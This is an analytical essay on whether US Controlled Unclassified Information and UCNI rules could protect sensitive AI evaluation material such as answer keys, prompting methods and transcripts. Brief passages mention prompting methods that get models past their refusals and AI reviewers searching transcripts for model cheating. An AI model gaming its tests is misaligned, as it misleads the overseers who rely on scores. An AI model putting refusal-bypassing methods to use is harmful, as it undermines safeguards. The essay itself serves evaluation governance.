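# Controlled unclassified information as a middle tier for sensitive AI test material

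## Background: AI test material between public and classified

AI test material includes the questions, tasks, answer keys, grading rubrics, prompting methods, transcripts and scores used to measure what an AI model can do. Companies and government institutes test models before and after release. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Much test material is public, but owners withhold the material that would be useful to someone planning an attack. Usually, no official has classified the withheld material.

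A middle tier is any set of rules for unclassified information that the public is not allowed to have. The United States already runs middle tiers in other fields. The two most relevant to AI tests are Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), which covers many kinds of sensitive government information, and Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI), which covers a narrow set of nuclear subjects.

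### What a test consists of

A question in a test of bread baking might describe a sourdough loaf that rose for fourteen hours in a warm kitchen, spread flat on the baking stone and came out pale and dense. The model has to explain what went wrong. The answer key gives the correct answer, that the dough fermented too long. Because a model can word that answer in many ways, the test also needs a rubric to settle what earns credit. The rubric could give one point each for naming over-fermentation, explaining that the crust is pale because the yeast used up the sugars that brown it, and suggesting a remedy such as a cooler rise. An answer that advises the baker to wait longer would earn nothing. The grader may be a person or another AI model.

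The prompting method is everything the evaluator does to get the model's best work, including the wording of the instructions, the tools provided and the number of attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, calls this capability elicitation in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network warns that evaluators who do this badly can seriously misjudge what a model can do. Its guidance allows evaluators to adjust the prompts between runs so that the model refuses less often.

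A transcript is the full record of an attempt. CAISI (now CAISSI), the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses AI reviewers to search transcripts for cheating (CAISI, 2025). Those transcripts contain the instructions, the user's messages, the model's replies, every call the model made to an outside tool and the results of those calls. The score is the number at the end, such as two points out of three for this loaf, or perhaps 71 percent over two hundred loaves.

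All the parts of a test on a harmless subject could be published without objection, but on a dangerous subject some parts are much more sensitive than others. CAISI gives its reviewers the intended solutions to Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and these include reference exploits, meaning code that carries out the break-in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes a made-up question and answer to show how a developer might publish a test question safely. Only the pathogen and the trait to enhance are blacked out in the question, but the answer has four protocol steps of about 600 words and three containment procedures of about 450 removed. A transcript in which a model answers such a question well is as dangerous as the answer key because it has the same content. A prompting method that gets a model past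 its refusals would presumably work for other people too. The score doesn't include any dangerous instructions, although a malicious reader could use a very high one to choose which model to ask.

### Why evaluators keep it back

The obvious reason to restrict AI test material is that it may help somebody do harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "information hazards" for information that may be harmful to share. McCaslin and colleagues give as examples detailed advice on acquiring chemical or biological weapons or on critical parts of an attack, and little-known details about specific pathogens.

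Publication may also spoil the test. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, so a published answer key can end up in the next model's training data. That model may then score well from memory. Evaluators call this contamination, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists it as one reason a model's biological ability can look greater than it is. To reduce the risk, the International Network advises keeping the questions, the answers or both private, which makes the test a held-out test. A harmless test, such as the bread test, needs this protection as much as a weapons test does. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, from PYMNTS, reports that in 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on blind data, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

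Ownership and law can also restrict the release of test material. A company may treat its prompting methods as trade secrets. Outside evaluators can learn a good deal about the model itself, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Sometimes a statute, treaty or contract forbids the owner from releasing the material.

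These reasons call for different rules. A working protocol for something dangerous stays dangerous as long as it is correct and hard to find elsewhere, even after the test is retired. The rules should keep it from people who might use it, but the model's developer may well need to read it to fix the model.

A developer who trains a model on a held-out test's questions ruins the test, but a stranger who merely reads them does no damage. Once every good model gets nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them, its owner can publish the questions online.

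Trade secrets also differ because their owner can waive the restriction at any time, and the restriction is usually set by contract. Charnock and colleagues list nondisclosure agreements, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and access limited to what an evaluator's role requires. Someone holding a file labeled only "sensitive" cannot tell which of these rules applies or when it should end.

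Some developers already sort their tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model under Meta's safety framework, divides its chemical and biological tests into three groups: public tests, private tests of dual-use abilities (useful for both legitimate and harmful work), and private tests on tasks that map directly to harmful agents or deliberate stand-ins for them. The two private groups differ in how dangerous their subject matter is, so the division doesn't help classify a harmless test that the company wants to keep uncontaminated.

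### The public end, and what secrecy costs

The least restricted test material is published openly. The International Network advises most evaluators to start by surveying public benchmarks, and two of the software packages it names, Inspect and Moonshot, include many of them. Anyone can rerun an open test, find mistakes in its answer key, or argue that it does not measure what its makers intended.

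McCaslin and colleagues complain that developers' reports on new models frequently omit basic details of method, which leaves readers unable to replicate the results or judge how much they prove. They propose that developers give dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with national AI institutes.

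The drawbacks of secrecy are clearest in biology and chemistry. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who study how much AI helps people develop a weapon, or who publish the results, risk inadvertently breaking national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often use harmless stand-ins, measuring how much a model helps people synthesise a medicine or grow low-risk bacteria, and infer from the results how much it would help with dangerous work. Relevant data is also often classified, particularly data on states' use of AI. Developers report some of their tests in detail, some in outline and some not at all, because of concerns about sensitivity.

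Developers have to act on what their tests find. One study found that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their testing, that the models would help novices develop weapons. Outsiders can't see all the evidence they would need to judge whether those safeguards are too strict or too loose. Bengio and colleagues think this gap adds to already substantial uncertainty about the size of the risk, which is a reason to want a better option than either publishing an answer key or keeping it secret.

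### The classified end

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the US rules for classifying information on most subjects. It imposes four conditions. The official classifying the information must have the authority to do so. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight categories, including weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security. The official must also conclude that one could reasonably expect its release to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

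The size of that damage sets the level:

| Level | Damage that release could reasonably cause |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to national security |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

To read classified material, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that the person is eligible for access), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information. Several of the order's rules limit classification. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified. Basic research with no clear relation to national security cannot be classified. If the official cannot settle on an earlier end date, classification lasts ten years by default, or up to twenty-five if the material is sensitive enough. But officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the whole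 reveals something that the items do not reveal separately and that meets the standard for classification. This could matter for a test suite of several hundred innocuous questions. Some AI test material is meant to be classified, since a White House order of June 2026 requires agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities.

Nuclear weapons information has its own category, Restricted Data, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or moved to another category. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition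 automatically counts as Restricted Data until the Department of Energy's director of classification rules on it. Restricted Data has the same three level names as other classified information, but the test for Confidential is "undue risk to the common defense and security".

Outside the Defense Department, access to Restricted Data requires one of two special clearances, according to the Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026). A Q clearance covers every level, while an L clearance covers only Confidential. Documents containing Restricted Data never become public automatically on a set date, so a Department of Energy reviewer has to release them.

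Restricted Data can also include private work. If a company with no government contract writes test questions that reveal how a warhead works, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify them, but only in writing. The executive order has no equivalent provision for a virology exam that the government neither produced nor controls, even if the answers are dangerous.

### Two schemes in between

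The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains in *Exemption 1*, so an agency needs a different exemption to withhold an unclassified record.

CUI is the government's general-purpose middle tier. It covers unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. President Obama established it by executive order in November 2010 to replace more than a hundred labels that agencies had invented, such as For Official Use Only and Law Enforcement Sensitive, many of which had their own handling rules. The National Archives oversees the programme and keeps the CUI Registry, a public list of the categories and the legal authority behind each. The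 grounds for control range from privacy and export law to criminal investigations, so the label alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a document is.

UCNI is much narrower. Section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act directs the Secretary of Energy to prohibit the unauthorised spread of certain unclassified information about atomic energy defence programmes. According to the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*, it covers the design of nuclear facilities, the security measures that protect those facilities and their material, and weapons information that was once Restricted Data. The weapons information is the closest existing parallel to a dangerous AI test. Officials have decided that it no longer needs classification, but they still restrict it because they fear it could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction.

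Congress and the White House built both schemes for government information, but companies and researchers write much of the world's AI test material. The question is whether such schemes suit material that belongs between public and classified, such as an unclassified virology answer key that nobody should post, or a held-out test that is harmless to read but nearly useless once a model has trained on it.

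## How information becomes CUI

Legislation required some of the labels that CUI replaced, but agencies created others "simply out of perceived need", according to the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*. Many had no clear public definition, so someone who received a document with another agency's label could easily guess wrong about how to store it or whom to show it to.

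After the attacks of 11 September 2001, this became a national security problem, because poor communication between agencies had helped leave the country exposed. In December 2005 President George W. Bush told agencies to standardise how they handled "sensitive but unclassified" information, the loose category that included these labels. His May 2008 memorandum adopted the term CUI and, as CIO Wiki's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* notes, made the National Archives responsible for it. That policy covered only the Information Sharing Environment, the arrangements agencies use to share information about terrorism.

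President Obama revoked the memorandum in November 2010 with the White House's *Executive Order 13556* (2010), which extended CUI to the whole executive branch. Agencies then waited almost six years for detailed rules. Nextgov's *NARA preps for new info control rules* (2015) reported that officials still complained that the old methods were confusing and expensive. The Federal Register's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016) set out the detailed rules, which took effect on 14 November 2016 as 32 CFR Part 2002.

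### What counts as CUI

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) defines CUI as unclassified information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses, if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect it or limit who receives it.

Information can be CUI even if the government didn't write it. If a company sends CAISI an answer key, the government possesses that copy, which meets the first half of the definition. The company's own copy usually doesn't, because the definition excludes information that a private body keeps in its own systems, unless it came from an agency or was made or held for one. A test that a company writes under a government contract is a harder case.

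The second half of the definition concerns authority. A regulation is a rule that an agency has formally issued. A government-wide policy is one that binds agencies generally, as some directives from the White House budget office do. An agency's internal policy is not enough, so a laboratory director at NIST can't make something CUI with a memo to staff.

If a law permits control without requiring it, the permission has to be specific. A statute is specific enough if it provides that an agency "may" disclose the information or "is responsible for protecting" it, but an agency head's general power to run the agency and assess risks doesn't qualify. Agencies also can't cite FOIA as their authority, even though its exemptions let them refuse requests for many records. If they could, an agency could put handling restrictions on anything it might be able to withhold from a requester.

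Under the scheme's central rule, agencies may control unclassified information only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy permits it. Any unclassified information in the executive branch that needs control is CUI. Agencies may use only the published CUI categories for it, and the old labels are void. The Department of Commerce (2019), NIST's parent, repeats in its own policy that these categories are exclusive.

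The rule doesn't require agencies to publish information that isn't CUI, but they can't mark it with restrictions they invented and expect other people to obey them. Agencies may add words such as "Draft" or "Deliberative" to a CUI document, but those words mean only that the document isn't final.

### The Registry, and its two kinds of CUI

An official who wants to control a document can consult the CUI Registry, a list of the categories of information that qualify, instead of searching the statutes. The National Archives published the first registry in November 2011, after agencies submitted the kinds of information they wanted to protect and officials reviewed the submissions for legal authority, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Administration Identifies Unclassified Information to be Safeguarded*. The registry has more than 120 categories in 20 subject groupings, according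 to the Association of American Universities' *Current Security Control Regimes*. They include Archaeological Resources, Bank Secrecy, Whistleblower Identity and the Pesticide Producer Survey.

Each entry has a description, a marking and a list of authorities. The description can be much broader than the authority. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page for Export Controlled Research describes the category as relating to systematic investigation "in order to establish facts and reach new conclusions", which would cover all of science. The only authority listed is 15 CFR 734.8(b), a paragraph of the export regulations about when researchers are free to publish. Since information qualifies as CUI only if an authority covers it, an official has to read the authority as well as the description.

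Some authorities require or permit protection of information without specifying how. That information is CUI Basic, and a uniform set of default rules applies to it. Other authorities set particular handling rules, and information under those is CUI Specified. The Basic rules still apply to anything the Specified authority doesn't cover. A category can be Basic under one authority and Specified under another.

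The rules for CUI Specified may be stricter than those for CUI Basic, or just different. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that runs the scheme, the protections are in many cases the same except for one or two details.

### Designating and marking

An authorised holder designates an item as CUI by deciding that it falls into a Registry category. The holder can be a person, an agency or another organisation with permission to designate or handle CUI. Unlike an official who classifies a document, the holder doesn't have to identify or describe the damage that release would cause, because whoever wrote the underlying law has already decided that information of that kind deserves protection. This makes designation simpler, but even an extremely dangerous document qualifies only if a category covers it.

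The agency that designates the information, or approves the designation, applies the marking. The main part is a banner, which appears at the top of the page and has up to three elements separated by double slashes. In its training slides, the Information Security Oversight Office (2021) recommends bold, centred capitals where feasible. The first element is either "CUI" or "CONTROLLED", and it is the only one required for CUI Basic. For CUI Specified, the banner must also name the category, with the prefix "SP-". The banner may end with an approved limit on who may receive the document.

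| Banner | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CUI | CUI Basic, category not stated |
| CUI//ISVI | CUI Basic, Information Systems Vulnerability Information |
| CUI//SP-EXPT | CUI Specified, Export Controlled |
| CUI//SP-EXPT//NOFORN | The same, with no release to foreigners |

The document must also identify the designating agency, at least on the first page or cover, and, where feasible, give a date or event that ends control. If the underlying law requires a warning, the agency puts it outside the banner. For example, the Department of Defense's *Unclassified Control Nuclear Information* page gives a warning for UCNI that mentions civil and criminal sanctions.

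The regulation also encourages agencies to mark individual portions of a document. This would suit AI test material well, since an evaluator could mark the protocol in an answer key as CUI and the harmless question above it as uncontrolled. The handling rules still apply to CUI that someone forgot to mark, and marking a document that doesn't qualify counts as misuse of CUI.

### Where AI test material could fit

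No category has AI testing as its subject, so a test has to qualify through its content or its owner. These are the likeliest places for it:

| Category | Authority | Basic or Specified |
|---|---|---|
| Export Controlled | International Traffic in Arms Regulations or Export Administration Regulations | Either |
| Export Controlled Research | 15 CFR 734.8(b) | Basic |
| Controlled Technical Information | 48 CFR 252.204-7012 | Specified |
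| Information Systems Vulnerability Information | 44 USC 3554 and 3555(f) | Basic |
| UCNI (Energy) | Section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act, 42 USC 2168 | Either |
| General Proprietary Business Information | Probably the Trade Secrets Act, 18 USC 1905, among others | Either |

Of these categories, export control covers the widest range of subjects. The University of Texas at El Paso tells its researchers that information belongs in the Export Controlled category only if it falls under one of two sets of regulations. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military items, while the Export Administration Regulations cover mainly goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. An answer key on an alarming subject would qualify only if it contained technology that one of them controls.

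Controlled Technical Information covers technical information with a military or space application. The authority for this category is a clause in defence contracts. The National Archives includes data sets, studies and source code among its examples, so a test suite would not be excluded because of its form. A set of questions on missile guidance, written for the Pentagon to test a model on the subject, could well qualify unless the material is already lawfully public without restrictions.

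For hacking tests, the obvious CUI category is Information Systems Vulnerability Information. The National Archives describes it as information that could harm information systems if left unprotected, which seems to cover any working exploit, but both of the category's legal authorities belong to the federal information security law, which is concerned with agencies' own information and systems. Exploit code that works on software used by federal agencies would therefore probably qualify. The solution to a competition puzzle set on an invented server probably would not, although it might teach a novice the same technique.

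UCNI is the closest match for nuclear questions, and it has its own tests for what qualifies. Other nuclear categories may overlap with it. For example, the National Archives lists a General Nuclear category, which covers information about reactors, materials and security and is based on 42 USC 2077(a), 42 USC 2156 and 10 CFR 810.8.

Whether material counts as General Proprietary Business Information depends on who owns it. The National Archives' description of the category includes trade secrets and product research and development. The examples on the Department of Defense's *General Proprietary Business Information* page closely follow the wording of the Trade Secrets Act, which forbids federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without legal authorisation. If a developer gives CAISSI a confidential prompting method, or a private test that it uses to improve its models, this category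 seems the natural fit, and it would apply whatever the test's subject.

### The missing categories

The National Archives' list of markings has no category for hazardous biology as such. Genetic Information and Health Information are privacy categories, and Toxic Substances takes its marking, TSCA, from the law on industrial chemicals. But seven categories deal with nuclear subjects. The National Archives describes one of these, Nuclear Security-Related Information, as covering material that could be useful to a terrorist in a potential attack. A virology answer key would fit that description, but the category doesn't cover it because its legal authority is part of the Atomic Energy Act.

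Export law covers some sensitive test material. The University of Alabama's *Export-Controlled Biological Materials and Chemicals* warns staff that they need a licence to export any quantity of the listed biological materials, which include genetic elements associated with the ability to cause disease. The regulations can also control the know-how for producing a listed agent, so an answer key with a production protocol for one might count as Export Controlled. OpenAI's o3 did better than most experts at troubleshooting problems such as a failed cell culture, but a question of that kind probably wouldn't count if the answer is the same for harmless and dangerous viruses.

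Another possible source of authority is the law on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most tightly. The law requires holders to register and follow security rules, and the U.S. Code provides for a national database of who has which agent and where. If this law can support CUI controls, they would most naturally apply to that database. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous are a different kind of information, and a model can produce them for someone who has no pathogen and has never registered.

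There also seems to be no category for a test that is withheld only because disclosure would spoil it. Two federal provisions address this problem, but they were written for tests taken by people, not language models. The regulations for Sensitive Security Information, a transport category, cover tests given to airport security screeners (49 CFR 1520.5), and the Privacy Act has an exemption for federal hiring exams whose disclosure would compromise their fairness.

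Oddly, a harmless test such as a private exam on bread baking may qualify as proprietary information if a company sends it to NIST, but not if NIST's own staff write it, because it would not be a company's secret. NIST's programme of tests on blind data could run into this problem. Its staff can leave the questions unpublished and look for an exemption if someone requests them under FOIA, but they can't mark the questions CUI just because a model might memorise the answers.

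### Adding a category

Filling either gap first requires a law or policy to serve as the authority for protecting the information. The GSA (2024), the agency that manages federal buildings and much federal purchasing, tells its staff that a new category needs a corresponding authority under which the information "will and should be protected". An agency's senior CUI official submits that authority to the National Archives, or coordinates with the Archives in advance if the law or policy is still a proposal. Agencies may use the category only after the Archives approves it and publishes it in the Registry. A new authority with special handling rules must also meet the "very high threshold" that the Information Security Oversight Office sets for departing from the Basic protections.

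How long this takes depends on the authority. Congress would have to pass a new statute on dangerous biological information. An agency that already had a suitable statute could write a regulation under it, usually after inviting public comment. The quickest option would probably be a government-wide policy, because the White House can issue one without waiting for Congress.

The National Archives can act quickly once it has a category to approve. The change log in its *CUI Registry* lists sixteen new categories between 26 September and 29 October 2018. The most recent new category, Operations Security, dates from April 2020, and the log's last entry of any kind is from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released.

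### Is the authority requirement worth its cost?

Requiring an authority limits secrecy because the people who want to keep something secret can't give themselves permission. Steven Aftergood, who wrote the newsletter *Secrecy News*, stressed in 2010 that the new order banned improvised markings and made the standard marking subject to approval and oversight from outside the agency. Officials otherwise have an incentive to restrict too much, because they may well be blamed for releasing a harmful document, while hardly anyone notices one that was needlessly withheld.

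An agency that had just bought an expensive chatbot might want to hide the test transcripts in which the chatbot failed. The regulation forbids agencies to use CUI markings to hide ineptitude or embarrassment, but motives are hard to prove. It is much easier to ask which law the agency is relying on and look it up.

An obvious objection to requiring an existing authority is that new hazards arrive before the laws that would cover them. Suppose an official at CAISI has a transcript in which a model corrects someone's mistakes in growing a dangerous virus. If no existing authority fits, the official can try to have the transcript classified, but it must stay unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. Leaving it uncontrolled would mean relying on colleagues' discretion. The official could also stretch a broad CUI category, such as Export Controlled, to cover it,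 but if enough officials did that, readers would again have to guess what a label meant.

The National Archives can also add categories to the Registry provisionally, without citing a statute. Nine of the categories added in 2018 are provisional, and all nine remain on the list. One, for the Department of Homeland Security, includes information on "developing or current technology" whose release could hinder the department's objectives. The only authority listed for it is "Provisional Approval 2018-09-07". The same authority is listed for Operations Security Information, which covers unclassified indicators of the government's intentions, capabilities or activities. The Archives could presumably cover hazardous biology in this way too, but these two categories are worded so broadly that an outsider would struggle to show that an agency had misused them.

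A government-wide policy would handle new hazards better, because it counts as an authority under the existing rule. The White House could define the biological protocols that need protection and exclude ordinary virology, without letting every agency invent labels again. The lack of a biology category is therefore a stronger objection to the current Registry than to requiring an authority.

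## How UCNI is identified

UCNI began with a statute that Congress wrote for one hazard, a kind of authority that dangerous biology lacks. In 1981 Congress and the Department of Energy feared that terrorists or other criminals would attack the government's nuclear weapons programme. The department already classified much of its information about the programme, but it later explained that legal or operational reasons prevented it from classifying everything sensitive.

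In 1980, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, to protect details of their security as Safeguards Information. It followed that precedent in December 1981, when it added section 148 to the Atomic Energy Act so that the Department of Energy would do much the same for its own plants. The U.S. Code's *Dissemination of unclassified information* (2021) records that in January 1983 Congress limited the section to "atomic energy defense programs" and allowed courts to review the Secretary of Energy's decisions.

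### Objections to the first rule

Section 148 required the department to invite public comment before issuing regulations. The department published its first proposal on 1 April 1983, and the response was hostile, according to Physics Today's *DOE proposal to restrict nuclear information strongly opposed*. The draft defined nuclear material as any material the Secretary determined to be nuclear material. Another clause let the Secretary designate information the regulation did not describe. The National Archives called it bad policy to protect a category "which is yet to be defined". Eighteen Democratic members of Congress complained that they had authorised only "minimum restrictions", a phrase in the statute.

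Stanford feared that the rule would reach its courses in physics, engineering and even arms control, as well as an unknowable part of its five million library volumes. The department did not plan to mark documents it had already released, so universities would have had to find the UCNI on their own shelves and would have faced penalties if they missed any. Librarians pointed out that 36 academic libraries held more than 300,000 microfiche of the department's reports. Nevada worried about losing radiation exposure data for workers at its nuclear test site. It also feared that the rule could affect claims against the government over southern Nevadans' exposure to radiation from above-ground weapons tests.

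Thomas Davies, a retired rear admiral, argued that secrecy could also make nuclear material less secure. The New York Times had used FOIA to make the department disclose how much nuclear material was unaccounted for at commercial processing plants. Davies said the disclosure had led to better controls. A rule that let officials withhold such figures might have protected the plants from embarrassment and left the material easier to steal.

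The department first replied that its critics had misunderstood the rule, then delayed it and held public hearings. F. Charles Gilbert, a senior official in its nuclear materials programme, testified that the restrictions were necessary because terrorists were becoming more sophisticated. He said the rule covered only information produced by, for or under the control of the government, and that the department did not intend to restrict material that had already spread widely.

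A revised proposal in August 1984 put that last assurance in writing. The Department of Energy would not retrieve documents from public or university libraries, and libraries would not have to review unmarked ones, according to the Association of College & Research Libraries' *Washington Hotline*. The department also agreed to release the harmless parts of documents that contained UCNI. Sandra Peterson, who testified for the American Library Association on both drafts, still questioned restricting unclassified information but praised the department for listening. The department issued the final rule on 22 April 1985, more than three years after Congress passed the statute.

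By 2007 the department had decided that people were applying the rule too broadly. It proposed tighter definitions that September, and the rewritten rule took effect in December 2008.

### The five criteria

Under 10 CFR Part 1017, the Secretary of Energy, or someone the Secretary designates, decides what information is UCNI. Trained reviewers then decide whether a particular document contains any. To qualify as UCNI, information must meet all five criteria.

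UCNI must first be government information. The Department of Energy defines this as "any fact or concept" that the government owns, produces, pays someone to produce or otherwise controls. A fact that the government gives to a company is still government information.

Second, the information must concern atomic energy defence programmes. These are government activities, equipment and facilities capable of making, testing, moving or retiring nuclear weapons, or of producing, using or moving the material for them. The 2008 rewrite added the word "capable" to cover technology that the department no longer used for weapons, such as gaseous diffusion, an old method of enriching uranium that could still help someone else.

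The Department of Defense has a parallel version of UCNI under a separate statute, 10 U.S.C. 128, and Part 1017 does not apply to information controlled under that statute. A reader therefore can't tell from the label alone which department's criteria an official used.

Third, the information must fall into one of three subject areas:

- the design of facilities that produce or use special nuclear material
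- security measures that physically protect those facilities, the nuclear material in them, or nuclear material in transit
- the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons or components that were once classified as Restricted Data

Under the fourth criterion, the adverse effect test, the Secretary must find that unauthorised release "could reasonably be expected to result in a significant adverse effect" on public health and safety or on the common defence and security. The release would have to cause this effect "by significantly increasing the likelihood of" either the illegal production of a nuclear weapon or the theft, diversion or sabotage of nuclear material, equipment or facilities. Illegal production includes production that violates a treaty such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

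Both the effect and the increase in likelihood have to be significant, so a detail that would make a theft very slightly easier does not qualify. Information that would do serious damage in some other way, for instance by weakening the American position in a trade negotiation, does not qualify either.

Judging an increase also requires a baseline. Under Section 148, the Secretary may consider how likely the harm would be if the information had never been available to anyone. The baseline would matter a great deal for an AI test. A laboratory protocol scattered across a dozen obscure papers adds little for a reader who could find the papers anyway, but much more compared with a world in which nobody had written them.

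Finally, the information must not be exempt. There are four exemptions:

- Safeguards Information, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls
- basic scientific information, meaning the results of research that aims at fundamental knowledge and not at a practical application
- radiation exposure data and all other personal health information
- information about transporting low-level radioactive waste

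The exemptions for basic science and exposure data match two of the complaints from 1983.

The regulation also forbids officials from using the label to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or organisation embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that doesn't qualify. The CUI rules contain a similar ban, but an official applying the UCNI label must also point to a finding of harm, which makes a bad motive harder to disguise.

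### Reviewers and written guidance

Anyone who writes or holds a document that might contain UCNI must send it to a Reviewing Official before finalising it, filing it or sending it outside the organisation. Reviewing Officials can be federal employees or contractors. They must complete approved training and pass a test, and their authority lasts at most three years, after which they must retake the test. The authority applies only in their current job, and they can't delegate it.

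The official first checks whether the document is already "widely disseminated in the public domain". It counts as public if, for example, someone could find it in a public library or with an ordinary internet search. A public document can't be controlled as UCNI, even if it would be useful to a thief. In 2008 one commenter objected that a determined criminal could ask a librarian to find a forgotten report. The Department of Energy replied that a report anyone can find at a library, with or without help, is public.

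The check applies to documents, not facts. If a library received a report in 1960 but nobody can now find a copy outside the department, the department may control the copies it still has. It may also control the same information in a different document that isn't public. An AI test question assembled from published papers could therefore qualify even though the papers could not.

If the document isn't public, the official compares it with written guidance that details what the Secretary has decided is UCNI. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (1993), a guideline for reviewing sites, has separate headings for what is not UCNI and what is no longer UCNI. If no guidance covers the information but the official thinks it should be UCNI, the official sends the document and a written recommendation to a more senior official.

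Reviewing Officials are not supposed to apply the adverse effect test themselves. Before the 2008 rewrite, a separate Controlling Official applied it and used the results to write the guidance. The Department of Energy admitted that this division of responsibility had caused confusion for twenty years. The most common error was that reviewers judged the harm of each document themselves instead of following the guidance. The new rule abolished the position of Controlling Official and left the test to the Secretary or a designee.

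Two reviewers who each ask whether a paragraph would help a terrorist may well disagree, and both have reason to err towards control. They are less likely to disagree about whether it gives a detail that appears on a list, but someone with a good understanding of the danger has to write that list first.

When a reviewing official finds UCNI in a document, the marking on the front gives the official's name and organisation, the date and the guidance used. A reader who thinks the decision is wrong therefore knows whom to ask and which guidance to check. If someone requests the document under FOIA, a separate Denying Official must check that the reviewing official interpreted the guidance correctly before refusing the request. The requester can then challenge the refusal in court.

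By the end of each quarter, the department's classification office must also issue a report on any information it has determined to be UCNI for the first time. The report must explain how the information meets the criteria and why the decision protects only the minimum necessary. Anyone can request a copy in writing. In 1984 Peterson asked the department to send the reports to federal depository libraries as well, but the regulation doesn't require this. Congress repealed the statute's section on quarterly reports in January 2013, but the regulation still requires them.

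### Weapons information that has left classification

The third subject area, weapons information, makes UCNI an intermediate tier between classified and public information. Weapons information qualifies only if it was once Restricted Data, while facility designs and guard procedures can become UCNI without ever having been classified.

Information can move from classified to UCNI to uncontrolled. New information about how a weapon works starts as Restricted Data. If the department declassifies it, anyone could ordinarily publish it, but Section 148 lets the department control it as UCNI if it meets the adverse effect test. People who need it for government-authorised work can then use it without a clearance. Later, if the guidance no longer covers it, an official can remove the control.

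The adverse effect test for UCNI covers information that would significantly increase the chance of an illegal nuclear weapon. One commenter observed in 2008 that the department's own guidance could classify such information. The commenter suggested deleting the word "significant" before "adverse effect", which would have extended UCNI to information with milder effects. The department kept the word because the statute contains it.

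The gap between the two standards therefore seems narrow, at least for weapons. The Department of Energy's employee brochure, *What Is UCNI?*, gives examples such as alarm systems, guard procedures, transport routes and the specifications of critical processing equipment, but none for weapons. A middle tier is easier to understand for physical security, since a guard or contractor may need to know the patrol procedure without needing any nuclear secrets.

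The intermediate stage also works only if the department uses it before the information gets out, because a reviewer can't mark an already published encyclopedia as UCNI. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It gave up after officials told a Senate subcommittee that the information was on open library shelves, including at the government's own weapons laboratories. *Physics Today* added that two of the three concepts at issue had been in an encyclopedia since 1970.

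AI test material could use a similar intermediate stage. Suppose an agency writes a classified test and later concludes that its questions no longer meet the standard for classification, but some of the answers might still help an attacker. A rule like the one for the third subject area would let the agency share them with uncleared model developers without making them public. It would not cover a test that was never classified, such as a company's virology exam.

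### Two questions put through the criteria

Suppose a national laboratory writes two questions for an AI model. One asks where the guard arrangements are weakest at a real government plant that assembles nuclear weapons, and its answer key draws on the plant's unpublished but unclassified security plan. The other asks how much of a radioactive sample with a half-life of eight days remains after 24 days (one eighth).

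| Criterion | Guard question | Half-life question |
|---|---|---|
| Government information | Met | Probably met, since a government laboratory produced it |
| Atomic energy defence programme | Met | Not met |
| One of the three subject areas | Met: physical security | Not met |
| Adverse effect test | Met if the Secretary has found that such weaknesses would significantly help a thief or saboteur | Not met |
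| Not exempt | Met | Not met: basic science |

The half-life question would fail even if it met four of the criteria, because it must meet all of them. If the laboratory had copied it from a published textbook, the textbook would already be public and could not be controlled. If the wording of the guard question reveals nothing about the plant, the laboratory could release the question and control only the answer key.

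Small changes to the guard question would change the result. If the laboratory invented the plant and relied on general knowledge of locks and patrols, the question would probably not concern a defence programme. If the question asked about a commercial power station, the right label might be Safeguards Information, which is exempt from UCNI.

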